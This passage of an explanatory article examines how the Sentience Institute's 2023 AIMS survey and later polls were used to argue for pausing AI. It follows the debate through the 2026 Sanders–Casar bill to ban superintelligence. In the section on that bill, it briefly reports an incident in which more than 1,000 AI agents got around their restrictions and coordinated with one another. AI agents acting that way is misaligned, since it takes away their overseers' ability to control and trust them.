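Much of the press release was about sentient AI. The headline mentioned both Americans' alarm about AI and their surprising concern for its rights, and the Sentience Institute recommended an opinion piece by its staff called "We Need an AI Rights Movement". Pauketat said the public wanted more safety and caution than the industry was showing, and that people were "not indifferent" to the interests of AI.

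The institute gave the sample sizes, the dates and a margin of error of about 3 points. It left out that the 63 per cent excluded people with no opinion, that respondents were not shown a definition of artificial general intelligence, and that 37 per cent had agreed with a statement opposing regulation that slows AI. A journalist would naturally have taken "63% support" to mean 63 out of every 100 adults, but only about 57 per cent of all respondents expressed support.

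In a later post, *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, the institute argued that AI safety advocates can "expect to be relatively successful with strong proposals for risk mitigation". It reasoned that most people want AI slowed down and expect very advanced systems within five years, and that research has found public opinion has a substantial effect on policymaking. By then, the institute was including support for a pause among its headline figures.

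The institute was more careful this time. It reported the 37 per cent, explained that it had not defined the main terms, and warned that policies much stricter or looser than the public wanted could cause a backlash. But it still presented the 63 per cent as a share of all respondents. The argument is weakest where it moves from opinion to policy, because politicians have most reason to act on a majority when its members care enough to vote on the issue, and the survey did not measure whether they did.

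### Who else used the figures

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, lists polls on its website. The AIMS entry on the current page, *Polls and surveys*, accurately repeats the published figures on support for campaigns and regulation to slow AI, for the pause, and for the ban on smarter-than-human AI. PauseAI does not mention the people with no opinion or the reversed question about regulation.

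A 2024 preview copy of the page, *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, has the same AIMS entry. It also has a Rethink Priorities poll, missing from the current page, in which 50 per cent supported a pause and 25 per cent opposed it. PauseAI may have had an ordinary reason for dropping the poll, such as its age, though the AIMS figures are just as old. The current page keeps one lukewarm result, an AI Policy Institute poll in which 49 per cent supported an international treaty banning smarter-than-human AI and 20 per cent opposed it.

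The 2023 article in Humanist Perspectives, evidently by Justin Bullock, who had worked on the supplement, made the fullest use of the survey to argue for slowing AI. He cited the 49 per cent who thought AI was moving too fast and the 33,700 signatures on the open letter as evidence that experts and the public shared the same worry. He called the results "a bit of a shock" because he had expected Americans' liking for free markets to produce little support for regulation. He told AI companies to take the results as a warning.

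Bullock used the lower percentages, which count everyone, so his numbers are easier to defend than the institute's. But he read more into the answers than the questions support. He described the 69 per cent as supporting a voluntary pause, but respondents read only "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", with no mention of whether it would be voluntary. He also wrote that several of Yudkowsky's proposals had majority support. That is fair for limits on large data centers, but Yudkowsky was also willing to have governments bomb data centers that broke the rules, and the survey had no question about that.

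Other campaigners relied on other polls. The consumer group Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) drew on a 2023 survey by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute and on a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66 per cent agreed that AI development needs to slow down. The Future of Life Institute ran its own survey. News coverage of AIMS in 2024 focused on sentience, with BroBible, following New Scientist, reporting that a fifth of Americans thought AI was already sentient.

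### Broad support, low priority

Campaigners used such polls to argue that if most people want a pause, a politician who proposes one is not taking an extreme position, and that the companies or Congress, rather than voters, are the obstacle.

In its September 2023 review, AI Impacts gave reasons for doubt. Fewer than 1 per cent of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem. When pollsters asked about AI alongside other threats, people worried more about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. When people thought of the dangers of AI, misinformation, automation and loss of privacy came to mind more readily than losing control of AI, which is the main reason campaigners want a pause.

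Support for slowing down also depended on the alternatives offered. When the polling company Public First included a middle option, 39 per cent chose to continue at around the same pace, 33 per cent to slow down and 11 per cent to accelerate. The AI Policy Institute, which favours caution, asked about a "legally enforced" pause on advanced research and found 49 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. Neither supporters nor opponents were a majority in either poll. A politician in 2023 could have backed or ignored a pause without angering many voters.

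### "Good policy, bad politics"

Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, argued that campaigners were asking for the wrong thing. He compared them with people who oppose new housing in their neighbourhoods. Those people rarely say they are against houses, but ask for houses that are affordable, suit the existing residents and spare wildlife. Each demand is hard to argue with, and together they can stop a great deal of building. By this logic, someone who wants AI to slow down should ask for safety requirements without using the word "pause".

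Polls from that year give Clare some support. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) reported 51 per cent support for a pause and 70 per cent for regulating AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. AIMS seems to contradict this, since 69 per cent of all its respondents supported a pause and 64 per cent supported regulation. But the AIMS statement was about regulation "that slows down AI development", so it included the drawback that Clare wanted campaigners not to mention.

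Some supporters of a pause objected that this was dishonest. They argued that people who believe AI development should stop should say so, because the public cannot judge a danger that experts play down for tactical reasons. Others thought the word "pause" was useful even if no law followed, since it drew attention to the risk of extinction and made work at AI companies less respectable. A commenter on Clare's post thought much of the dispute was about wording, but expected some campaigners to start seeing the companies as opponents to defeat rather than people to persuade.

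Some people shared the campaigners' fears but doubted the policy. Some of them worried that public pressure would lead companies to spend their effort on looking safe, and preferred a conditional pause, which would begin only if tests showed that a model had dangerous abilities. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* that AI might soon transform a world that was unprepared for it, but he had reservations about a badly designed pause. He was promoting responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise in advance to stop if a model becomes too capable for their safeguards. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

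The argument returned on 25 March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders introduced *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, a bill that would stop construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The Senate referred it to its commerce committee. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" and argued that a ban on building the data centers that advanced AI needs would crash the AI market and pause the progress it drives.

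Later events went against Leicht's political judgement on data centers. By August, the Republican candidates for senator in Michigan and governor in Pennsylvania supported pauses on construction, and New York had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest sites. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) also reported that most Democrats had rejected the idea when Sanders first backed it in late 2025.

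When Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's call to stop building machines that humans cannot control, none embraced it and about half did not reply. The closest thing to criticism came from Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, who said, "A pause is fine — but then what?" This is what one would expect if a pause were popular in polls but few voters were demanding it.

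### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

No pollster has published answers to the AIMS pause question from these years, so the only comparisons are with different questions:

| Poll | Question | In favour of caution | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS supplement, 2023 | Pace of AI development | 49% too fast | 2.5% too slow |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe, or never | – |
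| Ipsos, March 2026 | AI development needs to slow down | 66% agree | – |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support | 25% oppose |

The Ipsos poll that Public Citizen cited is the closest match to an AIMS question. In that poll, 66 per cent agreed that AI needs to slow down. This result is more comparable to the 64 per cent of all AIMS respondents who supported regulation that slows AI than to the 49 per cent who said in 2023 that the pace was too fast, because the AIMS question about pace also let people answer that it was fine. These polls therefore can't show whether more Americans want AI to slow down now than in 2023.

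The 64 per cent in the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey is harder to interpret, because it combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who want it once someone has shown that it is safe and controllable. Only the first group clearly supports a permanent ban. According to the Future of Life Institute, respondents who rated their knowledge of AI more highly tended to see both its benefits and its dangers, and wanted tighter safeguards. This is some evidence that people don't support caution only because they know little about AI.

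The Future of Life Institute has a stake in the answers because it organised the 2023 open letter. In October 2025 it publicised a call to prohibit superintelligence, and in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* it quoted a supporter who described the companies' race as "wildly out of step with what the public wants". On present evidence, that is a fair description of the pace of development, but it is less certain that the public wants a prohibition.

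### The proposal to pause AI and ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Sanders and Casar pointed to recent events, above all an incident in July in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got around their restrictions and coordinated with one another. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' Senate office, did not mention AIMS or any other poll.

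They also quoted the companies' promises, including Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause if its technology outpaced its safeguards, the kind of policy Karnofsky had promoted. Sanders's office wrote that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. That was a little harsh on OpenAI, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced in August that the company had temporarily paused some training.

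Six days after the announcement, the polling firm Data for Progress published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters. Sixty-eight per cent supported the proposal and 25 per cent opposed it. Support was 72 per cent among Democrats, 70 per cent among independents and 63 per cent among Republicans. The firm appears to have run the poll for itself, since Common Dreams, a progressive news site, named no outside client. Data for Progress is a progressive organisation, and AI Impacts had warned in 2023 that the firm might have an agenda.

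Among voters who took a side, 73 per cent were in favour. For the six-month pause in April 2023, the figure was 84 per cent in YouGov's first poll and 67 per cent in Rethink Priorities' survey. The new proposal was much more drastic, yet its support falls between the two. Either people have come to favour stricter limits, or they support the general idea of restraining AI largely regardless of how strict the measure is. The poll also combined the pause and the ban, so it doesn't show how many people wanted only one of them.

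Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill itself on 23 September, two weeks after voters answered. It defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whereas AIMS gave respondents no definition. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had made safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before releasing advanced systems, and people who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

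The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would not wait for them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to this. The AIMS figures are little help in judging public support for a pause by the United States alone, because the survey's statement on data centers specified a global ban. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, praised Casar and Sanders but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). President Trump, who describes AI as a race with China, had told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

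The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and it has not become law. But in the November midterms, voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). Sanders called this "an unmistakable message" to Congress. The results show that people will vote against AI infrastructure, which no poll in 2023 could establish. However, they may have been voting because of concerns about electricity bills or the neighbourhood, and they were not asked about superintelligence.

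Sanders gave that speech in the Senate on 2 December and declared AI a national emergency, although the power to do so belongs to the president. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency*, Curi (2026) described it as part of a political strategy built on human survival and a ban on superintelligence. Bills that Congress has not passed expire when a new Congress meets in January. In *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, Gioino (2026) reported that Sanders plans to try again then, this time with a Democratic majority in the Senate. Trump could still veto the bill if both chambers passed it.
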